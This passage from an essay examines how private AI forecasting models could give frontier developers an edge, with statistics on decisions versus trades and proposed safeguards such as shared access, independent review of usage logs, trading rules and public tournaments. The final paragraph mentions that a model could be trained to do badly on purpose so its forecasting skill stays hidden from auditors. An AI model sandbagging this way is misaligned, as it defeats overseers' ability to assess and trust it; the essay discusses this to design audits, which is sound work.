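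Neither case is evidence of forecasting skill. In *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026), the law firm Seward & Kissel distinguishes between people who are better than others at combining public information and people who know the future because they control it. An employee who knows a launch date is much closer to the second group, and would lose that advantage when betting on another company's launch.

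On a single contract, the employee has a much larger edge than a skilled outsider. But the employee might know about only a few launches a year, while the outsider could search thousands of contracts for wrong prices.

Inside knowledge is harder to separate from skill when the subject is AI progress in general. The best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that progress, and developers' staff see results from new models before anyone else. Suppose staff correctly put an event at 50% when outsiders put it at 5%. A bettor who staked the full Kelly amount on such events at the outsiders' odds would, in the long run, more than double their money per bet. The staff's advantage would come mostly from what they had seen, so it would disappear on a question about an election in Brazil.

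### Twenty decisions or thousands of trades

Suppose a developer's leaders make 20 major decisions during a six-month lead, such as when to launch a product or which law to oppose, and the private forecaster raises the share they get right from 55% to 60%. This is a rough guess, but it fits the earlier estimate for evenly balanced questions, since some of the decisions will have fairly obvious answers.

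The forecaster raises the expected number of right decisions from 11 to 12, but luck typically shifts that number by about two. The table compares this with the effect of the same improvement on hundreds or thousands of small trades. Its last column gives the chance of making more right decisions than an otherwise identical competitor without a private forecaster.

| Decisions or trades | Extra right calls | Typical effect of luck | Chance of beating the competitor |
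|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 56% |
| 400 | 20 | 10 | 92% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 31 | almost 100% |

With 20 decisions, the competitor would do better about 32% of the time, and the rest would be ties. The leaders couldn't tell whether the forecaster was helping, because getting 12 of the 20 right would raise the odds that their true rate was 60% rather than 55% by only about 11%.

An AI system could make 4,000 trades in six months by finding 22 opportunities a day. The results would be very reliable if the trades were independent, but the profit might be small for a frontier AI developer. If each trade is an even-money bet of $5,000, winning 60% of them instead of 55% adds $500 per trade on average, or $2 million in total. For comparison, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

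If each right decision is worth $1 billion, the one extra right decision the forecaster provides on average would be worth 500 times as much as the trades. But luck would typically move the total by more than $2 billion. The leaders would have good reason to use the forecaster, though they couldn't count on it to put them ahead.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to share the forecaster, because an edge disappears when rivals have the same forecasts. Davidson and colleagues advise making strategic capabilities public wherever possible. They consider this much safer than sharing weapons-design or hacking capabilities, and think most uses would benefit society. If a company can't release such a model, they recommend giving its board, many of its employees, outside auditors and politicians from several parties the same access as its chief executive.

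Access to the same model may not be enough if some people can use it much more than others. At $8 per forecast, a company with $8 million could ask a million questions, while a journalist with $800 could ask a hundred. The company would be more likely to find the few questions on which a better forecast would change a decision. To address this problem, Davidson and colleagues recommend extra rules where a few people control most of the computing power.

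Logs of internal use could help detect misuse when a company doesn't share its model. One question about how a senator will vote is ordinary lobbying research, but thousands of questions about how to weaken a regulator would be a warning sign. Davidson and colleagues therefore want reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions and compare them with each user's job. The reviewers would need to be independent of the company's leaders, and the company's security would have to prevent even senior executives from running an unlogged copy of the model.

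Trading rules would limit a different kind of misuse. OpenAI already bans employees from using confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets, and Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) urges other companies to check that their policies cover these markets. But a ban on using confidential information may not cover an employee who bets on a foreign election using an unreleased model's forecast, because the employee may have no secret information about the election. A company could explicitly ban personal trades based on unreleased models, but it would need a separate rule for trades on its own account.

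These safeguards would be easier to design if outsiders knew how well the private models could forecast. Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose the capabilities of models they use internally, and wrote in April 2025 that nothing required them to. To show how well its unreleased models forecast, a developer could enter them in public tournaments. Detecting the advantage from a six-month lead would take roughly 1,000 evenly balanced questions. An AI system could answer them in a day, but each answer could be scored only after the event was decided. Someone who wanted to hide the lead could train the model to do badly on purpose, so auditors would also need to examine the model and how the company had trained it.
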